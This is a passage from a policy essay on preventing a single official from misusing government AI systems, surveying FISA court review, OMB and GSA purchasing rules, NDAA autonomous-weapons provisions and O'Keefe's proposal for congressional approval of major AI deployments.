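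The inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions, and said the FBI had relied on unverified reports by a former British spy, Christopher Steele. He also concluded that the FBI had enough reason to open its wider investigation and that political bias had not influenced that decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ inspector general finds 17 'significant errors or omissions'*. But an FBI lawyer had doctored evidence used to renew the surveillance in 2017, as The Washington Times (2019) reported. He altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for another agency, when Page had given that agency information about his Russian contacts. That relationship would have helped explain contacts that the FBI presented as suspicious. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two orders lacked probable cause.

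The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications concerning Americans to see whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI was supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim, but it could not produce the file for four applications. Gordon (2020) reported that the other 25 all contained errors or inadequately supported facts, with an average of about 20 per application according to The Washington Times (2020). Many of these errors may not have mattered. The Justice Department told the court in April 2020 that in two cases where it had reported errors, there was still probable cause. But the department was judging its own work, and the court had approved the applications without knowing about the errors.

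Britain had a comparable failure outside its warrant process. In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* described serious and systemic failures in MI5's conduct in a case where courts had received false evidence. Judges are more independent than officials who depend on the minister, but they still rely on those officials for the facts.

These cases show that the American court can change what the government proposes and still miss falsehoods in what it approves, so the "formality" explanation is too simple. An AI model that drafts applications could make falsehoods harder to catch by correcting wrong dates and clarifying vague explanations that would make a reader suspicious, without making the underlying facts more accurate. IPCO already inspects AI tools that help prepare applications.

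### Section 702 and yearly approval

Section 702 of FISA shows what happens when a judge approves a program instead of individual targets. It let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Each year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the information collected. Analysts then chose the targets without returning to the court. The number of targets rose from 291,824 in 2024 to 349,823 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). By contrast, the court's individual orders for electronic surveillance covered between 500 and 999 people.

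Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, but orders already issued remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said the court gave a one-year approval in March, and collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. If Congress passes nothing by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

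In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702, and some members wanted to do so through the annual defense bill. Civil liberties groups wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

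The warrant dispute arises because the messages collected from foreigners include their conversations with Americans. The court had approved rules for searching these messages, but the FBI could run each search without asking a judge. Between 2020 and early 2022, its staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the applicable standards, according to an encyclopedia entry, *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The people they searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign.

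The FBI's recorded searches for Americans then fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes much of the drop to technical and policy controls and to greater caution among staff. This suggests that an agency can prevent many unnecessary searches without a judge approving each one. But Goitein (2026), a critic of the program, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher. An outside reviewer cannot check this from the FBI's totals, which would leave out any untracked searches.

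### What a judge would approve for AI

A judge could approve a single action by a government AI system, a purpose for which it may be used, a class of targets or the whole system. In the earlier example of an AI that recommends prosecutions, a single action would be one subpoena for one person's bank records. This is the easiest request to assess, but the judge could not tell from it whether the system was biased in choosing that person.

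Approval for a purpose, such as finding fraud in a farm subsidy program, would let the judge see the ranking rule and the data the system will search, but officials could stretch the purpose. Approval for a class of targets, such as companies that claimed more than $1 million in subsidies, would set a clearer boundary because software can check whether a company belongs to the class. The class could still be unfair if somebody picks the threshold to catch a political donor. Approval for the whole system would resemble Section 702, since the judge would approve general rules and the agency would decide whom they affect.

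The closest existing rule is Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act, which covers police use of live facial recognition in public places. Before each use, police must get approval from a judge or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. They can seek approval only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. National law must also permit the use. The judge or authority must find, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the time, area and people sought to what is strictly necessary.

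In a justified emergency, police can start using the system before they have approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The 24-hour limit in Article 5(3) applies to the request, unlike the British three-day limit, which applies to the judge's decision. Police also cannot make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

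Article 5(3) requires approval for "each use", but one use can scan every face that passes a camera. The judge approves a search for particular people in a particular place and period, and software then makes thousands of comparisons. Article 5(3) is a useful model for AI more generally because it sets limits that a machine can follow and does not require a judge to approve every step. Its scope is narrow, though. A separate, looser rule governs searches of recorded footage, and Article 5(3) does not cover an AI system that selects people for tax audits or prosecution.

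### Approvals at machine speed

If a judge needs half an hour to read a file, 1,000 proposed prosecutions would take 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of full-time work. Reviewing all 100,000 violations in the earlier example would take one judge about 25 years. Officials would then have a strong argument for asking the judge to approve the system once instead of each case. In a cyberattack that unfolds within three minutes, a judge may only be able to approve general rules in advance.

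IPCO's communications data work shows that people can individually review hundreds of thousands of requests a year if the requests are fairly uniform and trained staff decide them. But IPCO's funding for 2025/26 was about 4% lower than the year before, while it expected these applications to rise by another 8 or 9%. It warned that further cuts could slow decisions or make inspections less thorough. A government could therefore weaken review without changing the law by letting its AI systems produce more requests than the reviewers can read.

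Britain's bulk warrants offer a compromise. A judge approves the collection of a large body of communications, but an analyst needs separate approval before selecting content to identify a journalist's source or find confidential journalistic material. Commissioners approved eight such selections from intercepted material in 2024 and 15 from material obtained by hacking. A judge could similarly allow an AI system to look for subsidy fraud but require a new application before it investigates a member of Congress, a candidate or a journalist, or freezes anyone's bank account.

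The judge's approval, like a request that several officials sign, would need to specify the model, its instructions and its data, and include an expiry date. It should also cap the number of people the system may affect, and software could block any action beyond that cap.

Reviewing a random sample of actions later can recover some of the scrutiny lost through a broad approval, but it is much better at finding widespread abuse than abuse aimed at a few people. If a fraction q of a system's actions are improper and a reviewer can recognize them, a random sample of n actions misses them all with probability of about (1 − q)ⁿ. If 500 of 100,000 actions are improper, q is 0.005, and a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If an official targets only 40 people, with one improper action against each, the same sample has about a 21% chance, and the reviewer would need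 to check roughly 7,500 actions to reach 95%.

The prosecution example is harder because a reviewer would have to compare the people the system chose with those it passed over. If all 500 opponents of the government are among the 1,000 people chosen, a sample of 100 chosen people would include about 50 of them, while a sample of 100 from all 100,000 rule-breakers would probably include one or none. Even this small comparison would expose the bias if the agency had kept a record of everyone the system considered and the reviewer knew which affiliations to look for.

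The inspector general's review of a sample of 29 surveillance applications worked in much the same way. It found problems the court had missed, but it too came after the surveillance. A judge who learns from a sample that a ranking was biased can stop the system and order the agency to delete its results, but cannot give back the months someone has already spent in jail awaiting trial.

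## Federal purchasing rules for AI

When a judge approves a particular model with particular instructions, someone has to make sure the agency runs that model and keeps a record of it. Often only the company that sold the system can do this. A purchasing rule can therefore limit an official indirectly, by specifying what the company must build before the official uses the system.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies for the president, issues a memorandum on what their AI contracts must contain. A contracting officer, an official with authority to sign and change contracts, puts the required terms into the request for bids and then into the contract. The vendor must build software that meets those terms, and the agency can withhold payment or end the contract if the software doesn't. For the prosecution system in the earlier example, one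 term could require software that files charges only with three valid signatures. A directing official who wanted to remove that check would need help from both the contracting officer and the vendor.

Everyone on the government's side of an AI contract works for the executive branch, which weakens contract terms as a safeguard. If an agency stops enforcing a term, the vendor has little reason to honour it, and members of the public generally can't sue over a contract they didn't sign.

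### High-impact uses and their waivers

Three memoranda by OMB's director, Russell Vought, set the current rules. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is the primary basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on matters such as civil rights, credit, employment or safety. This definition covers many high-stakes actions, but agencies could dispute what counts as a "primary basis." An agency that uses AI to rank people for prosecutors could argue that the ranking is only advice and that the prosecutors make the decision. The requirements would then not apply to the ranking, even if prosecutors never looked at anyone outside the top thousand names.

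Agencies must assess the impact of high-impact AI systems and have people oversee them. This oversight alone doesn't prevent one official from controlling a system, because the person overseeing it may report to that official.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The officer must certify waivers every year and can revoke them. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* says agencies must also report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, which creates a record of their use. But the officer who grants waivers works inside the agency, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Someone whose job is to promote AI is a poor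 choice to approve exceptions to its safeguards.

Pilot programs can also be exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. A pilot covering forty people would meet the limit on scale even if all forty were political opponents.

### What the contract must contain

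M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers how agencies buy AI. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. Most of its terms protect the government from its vendors. Contracts must permanently forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. They must also avoid tying the agency to one vendor, and vendors may keep agency data only when they reasonably need it to do the work.

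Two provisions of M-25-22 could help to divide control. The first requires an agency to bring together officials with different expertise before it buys an AI system, probably including specialists in privacy, civil liberties and law. Someone outside the directing official's office would therefore hear about the planned use early. But the team's role is to inform the purchase, and an official can change what the system does long after the team has finished. The second provision requires the agency to keep access to whatever it needs to operate and monitor the system for as long as necessary. However, the memo only encourages agencies to obtain documentation that would let them explain the system's output and track its performance.

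### Truth-seeking and neutrality

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two "Unbiased AI Principles" in July 2025 for large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires a model to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

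*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) turned the principles into contract requirements. Every agency buying a language model must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that needs more assurance can request further details, including the vendor's standing instructions, the content its filters block, its bias test results, and changes made by any company between the developer and the agency. The memorandum discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights.

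Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". This helps justify ending the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which can make a contractor pay three times the government's loss for knowingly billing it under false pretences. A vendor that secretly trained its model to favour one party's donors could lose the contract and owe these damages.

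### How one official could still redirect the system

These rules restrain officials much less than vendors. If the directing official adds a standing instruction to rank one party's donors first, a vendor whose model follows it has probably broken no term of its contract, because the neutrality principle applies to developers and allows partisan judgments that the user prompts. M-26-04 lists "customizable system instructions" among the features an agency may want to know about.

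The official could choose a different model. Agencies don't have to apply M-26-04 to models they acquire under a free, open-source licence, although they should check those models first. An agency that builds its own model only has to consider whether to apply the requirements. None of the three memoranda stops an official from connecting one party's donor records and leaving out the other's, although privacy law might.

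All three exempt national security systems, which are federal information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or related work. OMB encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to these systems where practicable, and they are governed by other policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies entirely. The purchasing rules are therefore weakest for the systems that could do the most damage in a coup.

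An administration can also remove the rules. M-26-04 lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* recounts that M-25-21 and M-25-22 replaced two Biden administration memoranda, and that President Trump had earlier revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Although a new administration may keep much of what it inherits, a president who wanted to misuse government AI could withdraw all three current memoranda without asking Congress.

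OMB wrote these memoranda mainly to get agencies using AI quickly, avoid dependence on single suppliers and keep vendors' politics out of government software. They show that the government can make detailed demands of AI vendors, but few of its demands so far would restrain its own officials.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, so one clause in its contracts can apply to much of the government. GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and it would have overridden the vendor's terms of use.

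The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its weights, so a model trained to refuse to compile a file on an opposition senator could keep refusing. If the refusal came from a separate filter or a line in the acceptable use policy, the vendor would have had to remove that filter or line. The directing official's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether the purpose was lawful.

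Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a dispute over similar terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute has not ended federal purchasing of Claude. In October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic and offered agencies a 40% discount on usage, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

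GSA's March draft would have removed the vendor's veto over lawful uses of its product without giving a veto to anyone else, which would have left the directing official with more control than before. There is a reasonable argument for GSA's original position, because a veto gives an unelected company like Anthropic some power over public policy.

GSA published a revised proposal in June, after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) called substantial pushback from industry. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the revision limited the licence to the specific purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. The revision kept the ban on refusals based on vendor policy. Under the new licence, an official who bought a tool to find subsidy fraud could not simply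 use it to investigate campaign donors. A contracting officer could still write an order broad enough to cover both uses, for example by describing the purpose as "support for law enforcement".

GSA issued the final clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in late September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, which GSA can use before completing formal rulemaking. It stands until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through that process (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contracting officers must include it in new contracts it covers and may add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to add it in November to the catalogue of long-term contracts that agencies order from, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

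The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and instead requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond accurately and objectively. The clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies. The June proposal let the government suspend a model until the vendor fixed a performance problem, but GSA's final clause lets it suspend a model at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks the final text is less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes him as saying that it still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor.

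### Terms that would divide control

A clause meant to divide control would bring in a second body that the directing official does not supervise, such as an inspector general's office. It could use wording like this:

| Purpose | Possible contract term |
|---|---|
| Share the record | The contractor shall send the AI activity record to the agency and the second body at the same time, and shall not stop on the agency's request alone. |
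| Protect standing instructions | The contractor shall run only standing instructions signed by two listed officials, one from the agency and one from the second body. |
| Prevent silent replacement | The contractor shall run only the model version named in the order, and shall replace it only with the written consent of both bodies. |
| Report breaches | The contractor shall notify the second body within 72 hours if anyone breaks these terms or asks the contractor to do so. The agency shall not penalize it for notifying. |

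To share the record, a vendor has to capture the instructions, data searches and tool use behind each result, as well as the final answer. GSA's March draft similarly required systems to summarize their intermediate steps, list the sources they retrieved and explain which model handled a request and why. But many agencies buy AI from a reseller or an integrator, a company that builds another firm's model into its own product. OMB notes in M-26-04 that how much these sellers can tell the agency depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. So the contract term would have to bind whichever company can see the intermediate steps.

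The signature requirement is technically difficult to enforce because software often sends the standing instructions to a commercial model with every request, and the vendor can't tell from the text whether anyone approved them. One solution is for the two officials to sign a cryptographic hash of the approved instructions, as approvers would for other high-stakes actions. The vendor would compute the hash of the instructions in each request and reject any request whose hash didn't match. An official could try to evade this check by putting unapproved instructions in an ordinary prompt or in a document the system reads. So the term should cover any text the agency's software adds automatically, and the shared record should include the rest.

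GSA has gone furthest on model replacement. Under the June proposal, vendors would have had to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and let the agency try the successor alongside the old one. The final clause requires notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or increases its bias. Neither version requires anyone's consent, and notice offers little protection if the official who receives it asked for the change. A stronger term would require the vendor to keep the approved version running, label every answer with the version that produced it, and have an emergency procedure for security fixes. Keeping old versions running costs money, and a small vendor that resells someone else's model may be unable to do it.

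The breach report is the hardest term for a vendor to honour, because the vendor would be reporting on its customer. The final GSA clause already requires a vendor to report a material violation within 72 hours, but that report goes to the contracting officer and concerns the vendor's side of the contract. If the directing official told the vendor to switch off the log, the vendor would need permission to tell someone else, because the contract tightly restricts what it may do with government information. The vendor would also need protection from losing the contract, which would be hard to guarantee credibly while the government can suspend the model at any time without proving a fault.

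### Contracts that leave the vendor nothing to report

Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor deletes an agency's prompts and the model's answers as soon as it has processed them. This keeps tax files and investigators' notes from piling up on a company's servers, where employees or hackers could read them. GSA's March draft rules also restricted human review of government data and required the vendor to delete all of it when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. An official who ended a contract early could therefore cause the vendor to delete its copy of any evidence of misuse.

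The June proposal went further, requiring audit logs that, as Letson and colleagues describe them, track activity "without capturing or displaying actual government data". Such a log might show that an account ran 500 searches in one afternoon, but it would not show that they were all about donors to the opposition.

For the shared record, the vendor's software could resolve the conflict fairly cleanly by encrypting each entry so that only the second body can read it, sending it to that body, and deleting the original after confirming that the entry arrived. The vendor would retain nothing, and the government would have a copy outside the directing official's control. The second body would have to protect a large store of sensitive data. The contract would also have to define this transfer as a permitted use, since GSA's drafts barred vendors from using government data in any way not expressly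 allowed.

Signed instructions and fixed model versions cause fewer problems because the vendor needs to keep only the approved hashes and version numbers, which contain no tax files.

A vendor that cannot read prompts can report only the breaches it sees, such as a request to disable logging or a rejected set of instructions. It will not notice an official asking the AI to find something to charge forty named people with. An automatic filter could examine each prompt during processing and alert the second body without keeping a copy at the vendor, but most of its alerts would probably be false. Suppose an agency makes a million requests a month, of which 20 are abusive, and the filter catches 90% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of proper ones. It would produce about 1,018 alerts, only 18 of them real. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 170 hours, roughly one person's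 full-time work for the month. One agency could staff that, but an official who knew how the filter worked could word requests to avoid it.

The parties to a contract can also agree to change it. GSA's March draft expressly let the agency and vendor revise its terms on data, licensing and model changes for a particular order. A clause dividing control would need to forbid such changes without the second body's consent. GSA could still issue a new deviation that left the clause out of the next contract, and an agency that bought its AI outside GSA might never have included it.

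## Acts of Congress that prohibit or approve particular uses

An agency can waive a purchasing rule or leave a term out of its next contract, but it can't waive an act of Congress unless the act allows it, and the president can't repeal one alone. Congress could write three kinds of statute for the prosecution system in the earlier example. It could forbid any AI system to recommend whom to prosecute. It could permit this use but require the system to have a certain property, such as refusing unlawful orders. Or it could ban the use until Congress passes a law approving a particular system.

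Congress is considering bans and conditions on military AI in this year's defense bill. Much of the text builds on an existing Pentagon rule that the Pentagon can cancel by itself.

### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. They must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each shot. A commander can assess an area, decide to send the weapon in, and then let it operate alone.

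The directive divides control to some extent. A weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking American military officer, before formal development, and from a similar group of three before anyone uses it in operations. But the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, and all the approvers answer to the same secretary, so requiring several signatures adds almost no protection.

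The secretary can also rewrite the directive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered Secretary Pete Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Hegseth had written in a January strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", so he may not want to keep a rule that slows the department down.

So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does with the directive. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to it, and the next year's act requires annual reports on approved weapons until the end of 2029. The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of a waiver, including the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department doesn't have to send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected duration. These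 laws would alert Congress if the Pentagon weakened the directive, but wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, so members attach many other policies to it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 in June to approve its version for fiscal 2027.

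The committee's text would put the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgment into law. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against a realistic enemy, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The text doesn't directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

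The committee also adopted a ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Under the ban, the president alone would still make that decision. The ban doesn't cover the choice of nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

The committee's text would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association considers this protection less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. One of those bills, the AI Guardrails Act, would explicitly prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, according to Sen. Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Neither measure would affect the prosecution system, because the FBI, the tax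 authority and the Justice Department are not part of the military.

The House committee's text would leave more to the Pentagon, giving it a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying which commanders or operators authorize, supervise and end a use of force. The full House passed its bill on 22 July in a close, largely party-line vote. That version would also set up a program for reporting failures and vulnerabilities in the department's AI, according to MeriTalk.

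The full Senate has been unable to open debate on the bill, since the 14 July vote to do so was 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed. By September the two chambers were about to negotiate anyway, and POGO (2026), a government watchdog, noted that they could use the Senate committee's text without a vote by the full Senate. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong AI rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). In mid-November negotiators were still arguing over the bill's contents, and none of these provisions had become law. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no text agreed with the Senate, so the AI provisions still appear undecided.

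Even the strictest of these provisions would do little to divide control, because a single person can satisfy the requirement that a human be responsible. A general who personally ordered drones to surround a legislature would break other laws, but he would still be exercising ultimate human responsibility. The requirement to keep targeting records would help investigators prove afterwards what he did.

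A separate bipartisan House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI for the first five years, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported. Missile defense would be exempt. The bill comes a little closer to keeping one official from directing AI alone because it would give the commander independent evidence, but it would not give an independent colleague the power to refuse.

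### Requiring the system to follow the law

Instead of listing forbidden uses, Congress could require government AI systems to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They are mainly concerned with future agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert.

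The agents would have to obey a broad set of existing laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would place these duties on the AI itself, much as it places duties on corporations. The proposal is especially relevant to government because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from liability after they break the law.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because AI can already read and reason about statutes with some reliability. If an official ordered a system to copy the files on a citizen's computer, the system would look up the constitutional rule on searches and the relevant statutes and cases, then check whether the official had a warrant or an exception applied. It would refuse if the search were clearly illegal and consult a lawyer if the question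 were hard. If that lawyer worked for the official, though, the official would gain some influence over what the system treated as legal.

Congress would also need someone to check that each system has this property. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, partly for compliance with ethical principles. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A small group planning an abuse would probably want such a system, and the act doesn't make clear how the Pentagon would assess it.

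A law-following system would stop some versions of the biased prosecutions. The Constitution forbids the government from choosing defendants for their political views, so the system should refuse an order to charge forty people because they donated to the opposition. But it might accept an instruction to prioritize groups with foreign donors, or search only the donor records it could access, without learning why the official had connected one party's records and not the other's. Each of the 500 opponents is still guilty of something, and defendants find it very hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

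In a later article, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) accepts that a law-following system can't be relied on to avoid loopholes, because using a loophole is legal by definition. AI companies try to cover such gaps by giving their models something like good character as well as firm rules. Congress couldn't usefully define good character in a statute, but O'Keefe thinks it could judge whether a particular system has it, as senators do with nominees.

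### O'Keefe's approval scheme

The Senate confirms department heads but not clerks, because it has no time to examine every employee and each clerk can do only limited harm. O'Keefe argues that this arrangement makes less sense if a few AI systems can do nearly all of a department's work. The design of those systems would matter at least as much as who heads the department.

His scheme begins with a statute that lists protected uses, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Using AI for these purposes would be illegal unless a statute specifically allowed it. Many agencies do none of this work and could carry on as before.

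The statute would give agencies advance approval to use some classes of low-risk AI system, possibly including narrow AI (AI built for a limited task), and to develop and test any system. Development and testing would have a generous budget to attract vendors who might otherwise worry that Congress would reject the finished product.

Both exemptions would need careful wording. A simple scoring program is narrow AI, and it could put the government's 500 opponents among the top 1,000 names as easily as a more general model could. O'Keefe would exempt narrow systems because they are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be dangerous, but a biased ranking can do harm without replacing any prosecutors. An agency could also run a system on real tax files, call it a test, and pass the results to investigators. The statute could prevent this by barring agencies from using test results in any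 real case.

When a system is ready, the executive branch would send Congress a proposal describing the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may use it and for what. Committees would have been briefed during development and could have asked for particular tests. Congress could then amend the proposal, with help from its own expert staff, and pass it as an ordinary law. The general prohibition would still apply to every other system.

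### The prosecution system before Congress

O'Keefe's example is close to the prosecution system described earlier, but his system would also obtain warrants. Suppose the Justice Department asks Congress to approve such a system.

Congress might approve it only for subsidy fraud, for two years and for at most 1,000 recommended cases a year. The act could set the ranking rule, ban the use of political donor records and withhold the power to issue subpoenas or freeze bank accounts. It could also require the department to send committee members from both parties a regular sample of the people the system passed over. An official who wanted to turn the approved system against political opponents would then face these limits:

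| What the official does | Effect under the hypothetical act |
|---|---|
| Switches to another model | Illegal, unless the act permits the change |
| Retrains the model to favour one party | Illegal, but hard to detect from the model alone |
| Rewrites the ranking rule | Illegal without a new act |
| Connects donor records | Illegal, and could void the whole approval |
| Orders a search for charges against forty named opponents | Illegal, but only the AI activity record may reveal it |
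| Switches off the record | Illegal, and could void the whole approval |

The act would be most effective at controlling changes to the system, which an official might make only once but which affect many cases. A single abusive order would be just as illegal but much easier to hide.

Approvals could quickly become outdated because AI companies release new models many times a year, and having Congress vote on every security fix would be impractical. O'Keefe proposes that each act list permitted updates, such as maintenance, better user interfaces and stronger cybersecurity, and prohibit riskier new uses. Congress could also start with a small deployment and expand it as the system proved reliable.

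The agency would initially decide whether a change counted as maintenance, which is a problem because a new model might be more secure but also more likely to compile files on senators if asked. Congress could require the agency to repeat the original tests after any change of model and publish the results before using the new one. An expiry date would give Congress another chance to review the system, including any changes made to it.

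### Deadlock, vetoes and an allied Congress

O'Keefe concedes that giving a gridlocked Congress more work is a reasonable worry. Under his scheme, if Congress did nothing, even a well-designed system that would catch a lot of fraud would stay off. He answers that automating the executive branch without stronger congressional oversight would almost certainly be disastrous. He also notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations.

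I think this argument supports oversight in general better than it supports approval of each system. It doesn't show that Congress would vote in time. A short list of protected uses would limit the harm from delay, and Congress could adopt a procedure that guaranteed a vote within, say, 60 days. Congress has used similar procedures for trade agreements, but those procedures generally prohibit amendments, which O'Keefe's scheme relies on to add safeguards.

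A president who wanted to direct government AI freely could also veto the original prohibition. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain it.

Once the prohibition was in force, a veto would no longer help a president who wanted to use AI for protected purposes. If the president vetoed an approval because its safeguards were too strict, the system would remain illegal. But after an approval became law, the veto would be useful again, because Congress would need a new law to withdraw the approval and the president could veto that law. Congress couldn't reserve the power to cancel the approval by its own vote, since the Constitution bars such legislative vetoes. An expiry date would avoid this problem, because the president would have to persuade Congress to renew the approval.

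The scheme is weakest when the president's party controls Congress and wants the same abuse the president does. Congress would then resemble the approvers who all answer to one official, and it could approve a dangerous system or repeal the prohibition. The Senate minority would have some protection because most bills need 60 votes to end debate. July's vote on the defense bill showed that a minority can hold up even legislation that Congress passes every year. However, a determined majority could change the 60-vote rule.

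Some members of the president's party might still object to parts of a proposal in private and get them changed. They would also have to vote on a public text, or at least a public summary if the details were secret, and opponents could use that vote against them at the next election. No one faces that risk when an official secretly changes a model's instructions.

### Enforcing a prohibition

O'Keefe's proposal would impose civil and criminal penalties on federal employees who willfully broke the prohibition and on vendors who willfully helped them. He compares the scheme to two older laws. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 prohibits using regular military forces for domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Antideficiency Act prohibits federal employees from spending more than Congress has appropriated.

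Violating either law can lead to prison, but prosecutors have almost never enforced them. The Posse Comitatus Act has led to at most a handful of prosecutions in nearly 150 years, and no one is known to have been convicted under the Antideficiency Act. One reason is that the Justice Department, which would bring the charges, belongs to the same executive branch as the people it would charge. The president can also pardon violators. A later administration could prosecute anyone who was not pardoned, but an official who expects the president's party to stay in power might accept that risk.

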